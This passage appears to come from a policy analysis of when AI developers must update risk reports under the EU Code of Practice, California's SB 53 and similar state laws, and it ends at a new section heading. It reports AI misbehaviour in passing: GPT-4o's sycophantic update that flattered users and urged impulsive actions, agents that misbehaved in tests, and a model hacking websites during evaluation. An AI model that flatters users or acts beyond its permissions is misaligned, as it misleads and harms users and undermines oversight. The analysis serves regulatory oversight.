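A risk model like SaferAI's can show whether an update raises expected harm, but someone has to decide when to rerun it. For the most advanced AI models offered in the EU, that decision is governed by the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on July 10, 2025. Under this chapter, a developer (a "provider" in EU law) writes a Model Report before putting a model on the market and updates it when the reasons for calling the model safe weaken. The developer sends the report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for these models.

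Independent experts wrote the code, and signing it is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. The chapter applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk" under the Act, which presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. These providers must manage the risk whether or not they sign. Those that don't sign must prove compliance in some other way, and following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

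Enforcement began on August 2, 2026. The AI Office can now request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have another year, according to a Commission announcement republished in AICEP's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest.

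The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. Some of the questions concerned outside evaluations and monitoring after release, so the AI Office can already inspect a provider's updating practice.

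### The estimate and its safety margin

Providers must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk they identify. They must always include four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under Measure 3.4 of the code, an estimate can be a "risk score, risk matrix, probability distribution" or any other adequate format. The examples run from a single word such as "moderate" to a range of probabilities paired with a range of damages in euros, so Anthropic's "low" would probably qualify. Providers must use methods that are at least state of the art, but as Jackson and colleagues point out, the code does not define which methods those are.

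Besides the rating, the Model Report must describe the provider's risk modelling, its assumptions about how people will use the model, and all the evaluation results that bear on the risk, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when the model's full abilities are brought out.

That comparison shows how much an estimate depends on the safeguards. If they prevent 95% of the harm, an update that lowered this share to 90% would double the remaining harm, although the safeguards would still seem to work well.

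The provider then decides whether the risk is acceptable. Measure 4.1 requires it to define measurable tiers for each risk, based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Ziosi and colleagues contrast this approach, common in frontier AI, with established risk management, which starts from an explicit method for deciding how much risk is tolerable. The code allows providers to add risk estimates to their tiers but does not require it.

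The decision must also include a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after the assessment, the assessment is wrong (for instance because of under-elicitation), or the safeguards fail because someone gets around them or switches them off. The evidence a provider should consider includes the accuracy of similar past assessments. Anthropic's correction of its February rating is evidence of this kind, and it would justify a wider margin next time.

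The code doesn't specify the size of the margin. Suppose a provider limits expected yearly harm to €50 million. It thinks under-elicitation could make the true figure 20% higher than its estimate, improvements before the next assessment could add 30%, and weaker safeguards could add 10%. Together these multiply harm by 1.2 × 1.3 × 1.1, or about 1.7, so the provider should accept the model only if the estimate is below about €29 million. Another provider could allow 5% in total and still claim to have a margin. The AI Office would then have to show that 5% is not "appropriate for the systemic risk", which is the code's only standard for the margin's size.

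### Conditions stated in advance

Measure 7.2 requires the provider to justify in detail why the risk is acceptable and to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. In the cyber example of the previous section, the old version had an expected harm of $36 million against a limit of $50 million. Its provider could write that the justification fails if criminals' attempts rise from 100 a year to more than about 138, or if their success rate rises by more than 38%. Either change would give the provider a reason to update the report that it could not easily dismiss, because it wrote the condition itself.

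A vague condition such as "a significant rise in capability" would satisfy the wording of the measure, but nobody outside the company could tell whether it had been met.

The code requires rigorous evaluations but does not prescribe a sensitivity analysis. Its examples of rigour include large enough samples, measurements of statistical power, and repeated runs with stronger prompts or different safeguards. These checks show how much a test score depends on how the provider ran the test, but not how much the risk estimate depends on the assumed number of attackers or damage per attack. Jackson and colleagues warn that when data are sparse, a sensitivity analysis may reveal that a model's conclusions change across the plausible range of an input. Without the analysis, neither the provider nor the AI Office would find this out.

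A provider probably has to do some of this work to list the conditions for failure, since it has to ask how far each input could move before its conclusion changed. The AI Office could request the rest, because Article 91 of the Act, according to Mondaq, lets the Commission require any additional information it needs to check that a provider complies.

### Reasons to update

Under Measure 7.6, a provider must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification "has been materially undermined". The measure gives five examples of such grounds, and the table illustrates each one, mostly with events described earlier.

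| Ground for an update | Illustration |
|---|---|
| A condition that the provider listed in advance has occurred | Criminals' attempts pass 138 a year in the cyber example |
| The model's abilities, tendencies or tools change materially | Anthropic enables Claude to send email |
| People use the model, or build it into other systems, in a materially different way | Power companies start to let a model control equipment |
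| A serious incident or near miss occurs with this model or a similar one | A model under evaluation hacks real websites |
| New evidence suggests that the assessment was materially inaccurate | Anthropic learns that its filters never ran on contractors' traffic |

The last two grounds matter because they can apply even when the system has not changed. The fourth also covers other companies' models with similar abilities. For example, when OpenAI found that its agents had misbehaved in tests, other providers with similar models had a reason to check their own reports.

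For an ordinary change, the grounds for requiring an update are weaker than they first appear, because each of the code's examples counts only if it is material, and the provider is the first to judge whether it is. Anthropic's own policy gives the company similar discretion by using the word "significantly". But under the code, the provider must keep a record of its key decisions, and the AI Office can demand the documents behind the judgment.

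The code gives an "increase in inference compute" (the computing power a model uses while it answers) as an example of a material change. OpenAI's accidental cut to GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning time in January 2026 was a decrease, so it would not fit this example. OpenAI restored the setting in February, which raised compute only to its earlier level. A provider whose last assessment had covered that level would have learned nothing new about the model's abilities from the increase.

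### How quickly a provider must act

The deadline for updating a Model Report depends on the reason for the update. If the provider deliberately changes the model, it must finish the updated report and a full risk assessment before the change reaches the market. For any other reason, such as an incident or a new finding about old evidence, it has "a reasonable amount of time", which the code does not define in days. After the provider approves an update internally, it has five business days to give the AI Office access to the updated report. It may take up to 15 business days if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith and if it first sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding.

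A full assessment means identifying the risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the provider has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, including time to design, run and analyse them. That is longer than the average gap between Anthropic's launches in 2026, so a provider launching that often could not repeat every evaluation for every launch.

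The code avoids this problem by letting providers reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. It also has them run lighter tests, such as automated evaluations, at trigger points that they choose and justify beforehand. A trigger point might be a date, a stage of training, an increase in computing power, a new tool or a wider group of users. If a light test finds something, the provider must broaden its assessment or start a full one. The arrangement therefore depends on light tests, which are the kind most likely to saturate or miss hidden abilities.

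Each updated report must contain a changelog with a version number, a date, and an account of how and why the report changed. This helps readers tell whether an estimate rose because the system changed, such as when a new tool doubles the success rate, or because the provider's knowledge changed, such as when an old test turns out to be faulty. But the code does not require a provider to do what Anthropic did in August and restate its old estimate using the new knowledge. If an estimate changed for both reasons, the AI Office would not know how much each contributed without that restated figure.

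### The six-month rule

If a model is among a provider's most capable models on the market, the provider must also send an updated Model Report at least every six months, except in three situations.

The provider does not have to update the report if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools "have not changed" since the last one. The word "materially" is missing, so small changes count even if none was large enough to require an update when it happened. The six-month update should therefore include small changes that have added up. A change in attackers or evidence alone does not require this update, because the exception applies as long as the model itself stays the same.

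A provider is also excused if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, which saves it from writing two reports at nearly the same time. But customers may keep using the older model for a long time, and the six-month rule stops applying to it once newer models have surpassed it. After that, its report must change only if there is an incident, a discovery or another of the grounds in the table.

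The last exception covers any model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one with regard to every systemic risk.

### The test for a "similarly safe or safer" model

Full outside testing of every cheaper or more specialised version of a flagship model would be expensive and reveal little. Appendix 2 of the code lets a provider compare the new model with a "safe reference model" instead.

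The reference model must meet three conditions. First, it must either have completed the full assessment, with its risks judged acceptable and its Model Report submitted to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the chapter was published. Second, the provider must know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards, which the code assumes for a provider's own models. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

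The new model then has to pass three tests for the risk in question:

1. The provider foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
2. The new model's scores on relevant, up-to-date, "light-weight" benchmarks are all lower than or equal to those of the reference model, "within a negligible margin of error". The provider may disregard minor increases in ability that do not materially increase the risk.
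3. The provider knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reason to expect one.

For the last two tests, the provider must also take account of measurement error and missing information "by incorporating a sufficiently wide safety margin". This counts uncertainty against the provider, although a model can still pass with a slightly higher score if the difference is within the negligible margin. Together, the two margins resemble the non-inferiority test described with METR's time horizons, but the code does not set a largest acceptable rise or a level of confidence.

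Those missing numbers matter because the new model has to pass on every benchmark. Suppose a provider runs ten independent benchmarks on two models of equal ability. The new model would score higher on each one about half the time by chance. Without any allowance for error, it would pass all ten about 0.1% of the time. An allowance of two standard errors would raise this to about 79%.

If both models score about 70% and their results have a correlation of 0.6, the provider would need about 6,700 questions per benchmark to keep two standard errors of the score difference down to one percentage point, which might count as negligible. That is a lot for a light-weight test. With 500 questions, two standard errors come to about 3.7 points, and a provider that treated this as the permitted margin would get a larger margin by testing less. The word "negligible" should rule that out, but a number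 would be easier for the AI Office to enforce.

Saturated benchmarks create the opposite problem. Two models that both score 97% easily pass the second test even if one is far more capable, so the outcome depends on the third test and on what the provider knows or admits.

A model that passes all three tests still needs a Model Report, which must explain how the model meets the criteria. The table shows which other duties no longer apply.

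| Duty | Usual rule | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks and test the model internally | Required | Still required, though earlier work can be reused |
| Evaluation by independent outsiders | Required if the provider can find qualified evaluators | Excused |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Required | Excused |
| Six-monthly report for the most capable models | Required | Excused if the model passes for every systemic risk |
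| Public summary of the Model Report | Required where it helps to assess or reduce the risk | Excused |

Three of the four exemptions reduce the chance that someone outside the company will notice a mistake, which is a good reason to be strict about the test. If a reference model later loses its status, for instance because an incident shows that its risks were never acceptable, the provider has six months to find another or complete everything it skipped for the new model, which can stay on the market in the meantime.

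Models released before the chapter came out, such as OpenAI's o3, can serve as references without having gone through the assessment. The AI Office also has no enforcement powers over these models until August 2027. The damage is limited because the exemption can only help models about as capable as those of mid-2025 or less capable, and a new flagship would score far above them.

### Chained comparisons

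Suppose a provider updates a model twelve times, and each update makes it 8% riskier than the version before. After the twelfth update, the risk is about 2.5 times the original (1.08¹²). At one update every three and a half weeks, this would take about ten months.

| Update | Rise over the previous version | Rise over the original version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 8% | 26% |
| 6 | 8% | 59% |
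| 9 | 8% | 100% |
| 12 | 8% | 152% |

If the provider considered any rise below 25% immaterial, all twelve versions would pass when each was compared with the previous one, but the third would fail when compared with the original.

A fixed reference also makes the rise easier to detect. Suppose the original version succeeds on 50% of 500 test tasks, and the success rate grows by 8% with each update. The first update raises it to 54%. With a correlation of 0.6 between versions, the standard error of the difference is about two points, so the test would detect this rise only about half the time. By the third update the success rate is 63%, and the 13-point rise over the original is easy to detect because the standard error is still about two points.

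Appendix 2 does not mention chains, but its conditions seem to forbid the simplest kind, in which a model that used the exemptions becomes the reference for the next one. A reference model released after July 10, 2025 must have completed the full assessment. If a reference model loses that status, a provider that relied on it must carry out "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the assessment for the newer model. This wording implies that a model that used the exemptions has not completed the full assessment. A provider might argue that it has, because the code allows the exemptions and the model completed everything the code required. The text does not clearly rule out this reading, and the AI Office could settle the question with one sentence of guidance.

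Drift is possible even under the strict reading. A provider can put every version through the full assessment, including outside evaluation, and then use each version as the reference for the next. The only protection is then the provider's new decision each time on whether the risk is acceptable. This works if the provider measures acceptability against a fixed limit, but not if the limit is defined by comparison with models already on the market.

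### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* examines this weakness in companies' own safety policies. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper found that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use. It warns that with post-AI baselines, the risk each model adds can look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

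Risk can also build up this way across companies. If two rivals take turns releasing the twelve versions in the table, and each compares its model with the other's latest, risk still rises by a factor of 2.5 and neither has to report a rise of more than 8%.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It accepts that comparing a new model with others on the market can be valuable when assessing a particular release, but warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. It objects most strongly when a company justifies an open-weight release by comparing it with its own previous one, because nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it.

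Some companies' rules go further and let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones, as GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that if companies also took into account the systems they expect from competitors, each could behave recklessly because it predicted that the others would.

At a meeting with signatories on July 17, 2026, the AI Office said that providers may rely on marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and under strict requirements for evidence and procedure, according to the German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. This limits the use of competitors as an excuse, but it does not settle which baseline a provider should use in an ordinary estimate. The code defines the biological and cyber risks partly as "significantly lowering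 the barriers to entry" for attackers, but it does not specify the baseline for that comparison.

The code adopts a post-AI baseline in one place. It does not require a provider to protect a model against theft if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This is reasonable for a single model, because a thief would gain little. But the exemption extends to more capable models whenever someone publishes a stronger open-weight model, whether or not that release was safe.

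There are still good arguments for relative comparisons. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes assessing the difference in risk between a new AI system and the process it replaces, because the true outcomes needed for an absolute estimate are often delayed, expensive or unknowable. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* also describes marginal risk as generally easier to measure than absolute risk. The cyber example supports this, since the ratio between two versions was far more certain than the level of either. But a pre-AI baseline is getting so hard to observe that Jackson and colleagues expect that measuring the help attackers get from AI may soon require trials with recruited participants.

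The problem arises when the baseline moves. A provider can still benefit from the precision of comparing versions with each other if it holds one reference model fixed, multiplies the changes together and checks the total against a limit. To do this, it must keep the reference model in working order, but the code only requires it to keep the model's documentation, for ten years after release.

### Fixed dates or events

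Industry objected to fixed dates while the code was still a draft. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, criticised six-monthly reports on whether companies' safety frameworks were adequate and whether companies followed them. It called the reports "not risk-based", argued that they would divert safety engineers to redundant paperwork, and asked for updates only after "major shifts in a model's risk profile". The final version requires that assessment every 12 months, or sooner if there are grounds for one. The six-month rule for Model Reports is a separate duty, and its exceptions meet part of the objection because a provider whose model is unchanged does not have to file an update.

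The September 2026 workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues gives the industry view some support, since its experts preferred to update when the evidence changes. According to the paper, a calendar schedule can be too slow when things change fast and wasteful when they do not. Its example triggers are a much more capable model, a new kind of attack campaign, a new evaluation result and the failure of a core assumption, which are close to the grounds in Measure 7.6. But the experts did not agree on how often to update, and they objected to "fixed calendar schedules alone", not to any use of dates.

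Fixed review dates still matter because they limit how long a missed change can go unexamined. Suppose material changes occur at random times and a provider reviews its estimate only every 26 weeks. On average, a change goes unexamined for 13 weeks. If the provider also monitors for events and catches 80% of material changes within a week, the average delay falls to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 13, or 3.4 weeks. Without the fixed dates, it would still catch the 80% just as quickly, but the other 20% could go unexamined indefinitely.

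A fixed date forces a provider to look for problems even when nothing seems wrong, whereas an event can trigger an update only if someone notices it. Anthropic saw no event to react to during the 11 months when its filter was missing, and it looked for cases of unintended internet access only after another company had found some.

Providers also have an incentive to overlook events that would require an update. If updates depended only on such events, a company that monitored its models poorly would detect fewer of them and write fewer reports. The six-month rule limits this advantage, at least for a company's best models. Monitoring should also improve, because the AI Office told signatories at the July meeting that the risk assessment can include data on how people use a model.

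The question of when to update also applies to the code itself, because "state of the art" will mean something different in a few years. A statement published with the final version, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, urged the Commission to review the chapter on a regular schedule, for example every two years, so that providers could predict when the rules would change.

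Neither kind of trigger reliably catches the twelve small updates. None is material on its own, and at one every three and a half weeks, seven could reach users before the six-month report is due, raising risk by about 71%. A provider can close this gap without any change to the code by adding a total rise of, say, 25% in expected harm since the last full assessment to the conditions it lists under Measure 7.2. It would then have to write a new report before releasing the third update.

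## California's law: what counts as a substantially modified model

A provider that signs the EU code must update its report when the grounds for its safety judgment weaken, even if the model itself stays the same. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires a public report only when a developer releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, and it lets the developer decide what that phrase means.

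### What the law requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. Any company that trains such a model is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer whose yearly revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, exceeds $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish and follow a safety framework.

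The law deals only with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

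| Duty of a large developer | When | Who can read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Review of the safety framework | At least once a year | The public, within 30 days of a material change |

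Much of the transparency report describes the product, including its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They can put all this in a system card and redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. The state Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above the $500 million threshold. The penalty clause covers only large developers.

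### A phrase without a definition

The statute does not define "substantially modified", though it defines "deploy", "model weight" and "property". *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.law, requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it "determines when its frontier models are substantially modified enough" to need a new report. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified models, but they don't have to write a framework, so they don't have to put their test in writing.

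The law can plausibly be read in two ways. When it counts the calculations used to train a model, it includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" to an earlier model. These are changes made by further training, so a developer could argue that a model whose weights stay the same has not been modified. But the law also defines an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system", which could include tools and filters, and its purpose is to track catastrophic risk. On that reading, any change that could materially raise the risk should count as a substantial modification.

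No agency has an express power to define "substantially modified", so a definition would probably have to come from a new law or a court. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update three definitions, but all three concern which models and companies the law covers. Lawmakers substituted these recommendations for a power in an earlier draft that let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The law also does not define "material modification", the kind of change to a framework that obliges a developer to publish the new text (DLA Piper, 2025).

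Developers do not have to state in any of the reports how uncertain an estimate is. A developer whose analysts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe between 0.1% and 10% could publish a best guess of 1%, or the word "low". Only the ban on misleading statements pushes developers to say more. Leaving out a hundredfold range might well mislead readers, but the Attorney General would have to learn that the range existed and show that the developer had acted in bad faith or unreasonably.

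The law also has no counterpart to the EU's rule about new evidence. When Anthropic learned in 2026 that its biological filter had never run on its contractors' conversations, SB 53 did not oblige it to publish a corrected rating. Those conversations probably did not count as a deployment, because the law's definition excludes access given to third parties mainly to develop or evaluate a model. They might belong in the quarterly summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law.

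### New York and Illinois

New York copied the phrase in its RAISE Act. The governor signed the act on December 19, 2025, and an amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Like California's law, it requires a report for a substantially modified model and has large developers explain in their frameworks when a model has changed enough to count as substantially modified, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York differs in who can act later, because a new office within its financial regulator can adopt rules to implement the act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The office could therefore define the term without new legislation.

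Illinois followed with its own law on July 6, 2026. The law's main requirements include public transparency reports for new frontier models (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three states' laws as very similar in scope and substance, apart from the audits that only Illinois requires, so modified models probably get much the same treatment in Illinois. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties for large developers don't begin until January 1, 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

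### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An OpenAI update shows how hard the phrase "substantially modified" is to apply. In April 2025, eight months before SB 53 took effect, the company changed GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the change within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update and its withdrawal in unusual detail.

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. Each involved a new round of post-training, in which a developer adjusts an already trained model. The model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Staff usually test many small adjustments separately, then combine them into one candidate for release.

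The April candidate combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive eagerness to please). People tend to give agreeable answers a thumbs-up, so the new signal probably increased sycophancy further.

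The update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard test questions, including those about behaviour. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. But OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered direct harm by malicious users.

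OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release. Some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. The company gave more weight to its favourable numbers than to the testers' vague unease.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Counting the patched version, users encountered three different systems in less than a week.

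Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when it can't measure them precisely. It said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a version first. It also admitted that it hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

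### Would the update have counted?

If SB 53 had been in force and GPT-4o had been large enough to fall under it, the April update and the other personality updates would have made it a "substantially modified" model under a reading that counts any new round of training. The April update probably would not have counted if the term requires a material rise in catastrophic risk, because sycophancy does not obviously help anyone build a weapon, and a flattering model is still under its developer's control.

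A developer could disagree on that last point. The framework that xAI (2025) published to comply with SB 53 lists sycophancy among the tendencies that may heighten the risk of losing control of an AI system, and cites OpenAI's account of GPT-4o as an example. A company with that view would have a reason to count the GPT-4o update as a substantial modification. The same change could therefore require a report from one developer but not from another.

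Even if OpenAI had published a report, the public might have learned little from it. The report would have listed the release date, languages and intended uses, and summarised OpenAI's assessments of catastrophic risk, which do not cover sycophancy. It could not have described the sycophancy, because OpenAI had not measured it.

The law's definition of harm also leaves out most of what could have gone wrong. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If bad advice had led to serious injury for one user in a million, 500 people would have been hurt, ten times the law's threshold of 50. But the law counts only harm from a single incident, and these injuries would have happened in 500 separate incidents, all of which an estimate of expected harm would include.

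The case is relevant to every update that a developer judges to be minor. Before release, this update would have looked much like the style and tone updates in OpenAI's release notes for 2026. OpenAI judged it minor using tests that did not cover what changed. Testing each adjustment separately could not have corrected that judgment, because the problem came from the adjustments in combination. The most useful evidence arrived in the first two days of real use, and OpenAI could act on it quickly because it could still restore the old version. A developer that judges updates minor therefore needs to test the combined version and keep checking its judgment after release.

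### A tool, a computing budget and a filter

The weights stay the same in each of the following invented changes.

In the first, a developer gives its model a tool for running commands on other computers. The model could previously only write instructions for a person to follow, but with the tool it could carry out a cyberattack itself. The law's definition covers a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The tool can therefore make a whole category of harm possible, but a developer that considers only changes to the weights would not have to report it.

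The second is a larger computing budget per answer. Suppose the model completes a dangerous task 20% of the time, and the new budget lets it make five attempts and keep the best. If the attempts were independent and the system could recognise success, it would succeed 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, of the time. But attempts at the same task seldom are independent. If the model either always succeeded or always failed on each task, as GPT-5 did on many of METR's tasks, the extra attempts would add nothing. The true figure lies between 20% and 67%, and the developer can find it only by testing at the new budget.

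In the third case, a developer loosens a filter because it blocks too many harmless questions. xAI's framework allows deployment if the system answers less than 5% of restricted questions about biology and chemistry. If the looser filter raised that rate from 2% to 4%, twice as many dangerous answers would get through, but the system would still meet the limit. At 6%, deploying it would break the developer's own framework, which SB 53 punishes whether or not the model counts as modified. A numerical limit is easier to enforce than the phrase "substantially modified", though it allows any increase that stays below it.

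| Change | Reportable if only further training counts | Reportable if a material rise in catastrophic risk counts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update of April 2025 | Yes | Probably not |
| New tool | No | Yes, if it enables unsupervised attacks |
| Larger computing budget | No | Yes, if dangerous abilities rise enough |
| Looser filter | No | Yes, if enough dangerous answers get through |

The two readings give different results in every row. A developer that adopted the first would report the flattering chatbot but not the other three changes, which are more likely to matter for the harms the law addresses. The EU code avoids this problem by including changes to tools and to computing power per answer among its grounds for an update.

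### What developers have done since January 2026

The largest developers now commonly publish a framework and a safety report with each major new model. In April 2026, for example, Meta released an updated framework and a safety report for its Muse Spark model (Meta, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, 2026). Modified models have received much less attention.

xAI's framework does not explain when a model is substantially modified. It promises to adapt the framework itself before "major new capabilities" and after incidents, and to share benchmark results when it makes major new releases. Its other numerical limit is generous. On MASK, a test that puts models under pressure to lie, a model may be dishonest in just under half of cases and still qualify for release.

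OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both SB 53 and the EU code, does not define "substantially modified" either. It lists grounds for updating a report, including further post-training that materially changes a model's capabilities, but only for models subject to the EU's AI Act. Because OpenAI has declared this document its SB 53 framework, California might be able to penalise it for ignoring even those passages. The framework also says that OpenAI may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model, and that it treats a one-time capability test as a lower bound on what the model can do.

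OpenAI's version of the six-month rule lets the company skip the update if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". This restores the word "materially", which the code's drafters left out and which matters for small updates. The wording also drops tendencies and tools, so a more sycophantic model or one with a new tool could go without an update.

In the law's first months, Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advised companies' lawyers to define the law's undefined terms for themselves. Its example was "discover", since the 15-day deadline for reporting a serious incident starts when a company discovers it. The state had also not yet released its official reporting system.

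### Who checks

The most common criticism of SB 53 is that nobody has to check what developers report. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. In February 2026, for example, a watchdog group publicly accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

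The weakness is greater for modified models. Outsiders know that a report is due when a company launches a new model, but when it quietly changes an old one, only the company knows enough to ask whether the change was substantial. A whistleblower could report that the company hadn't followed its own test for substantial changes, but only if the company had written such a test.

Audits would help only in part. State Senator Scott Wiener's previous bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, included outside audits, but SB 53 does not (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). In September 2026 California passed two laws on who may audit AI systems and how independent those auditors must be, but developers still don't have to hire an auditor (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*).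 Illinois will require a yearly audit of compliance with its law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). At Anthropic's pace in 2026, one such audit would cover about 15 launches. If a framework has no rule for modified models, an auditor can report the omission but cannot judge whether a particular launch needed a report.

On November 18, 2026, Newsom released his advisers' recommendations for going further. They proposed that the state set baseline standards, that developers undergo independent testing through training, development and deployment, and that the state be able to order an emergency shutdown (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)). Testing during deployment could cover updates that developers had not called substantial.

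### The case for leaving the term open

Eight days earlier, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, had published *Trust but Verify* (2026), a long study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues of how to implement SB 53. It defends the law's basic design. Because AI changes so fast, it argues, early rules may lock in ineffective policies, while waiting may leave society exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, design their own practices and publish the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The study treats the level of detail in companies' frameworks as one of the choices that will shape the system for years, and it says California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. Some contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives developers' reports, so the study comes from people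 close to both the companies and the state.

Anthropic similarly argues for standards that can change as good practice emerges. Its proposal for a federal law would have developers update their system cards when models are "substantially modified", but it doesn't define the term either.

The argument is good because every simple definition has an obvious flaw. One based on training would miss changes to tools, computing budgets and filters. One based on a benchmark score would stop working once models saturated the benchmark. A rule that covered every change would produce a stream of reports on trivial edits to system prompts, which readers would soon ignore. There is also a political argument, since CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the stricter state bills on advanced AI had failed to gain traction, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

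If each developer published its test for whether a model has been substantially modified, the state could compare the tests, see which caught the updates that mattered, and write a definition from experience. But neither xAI nor OpenAI has published a test in its framework. California could fix that without a definition, because the law already requires large developers to explain how they decide, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty from one whose framework does not comply.

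## Nuclear plants: limits on the change in risk

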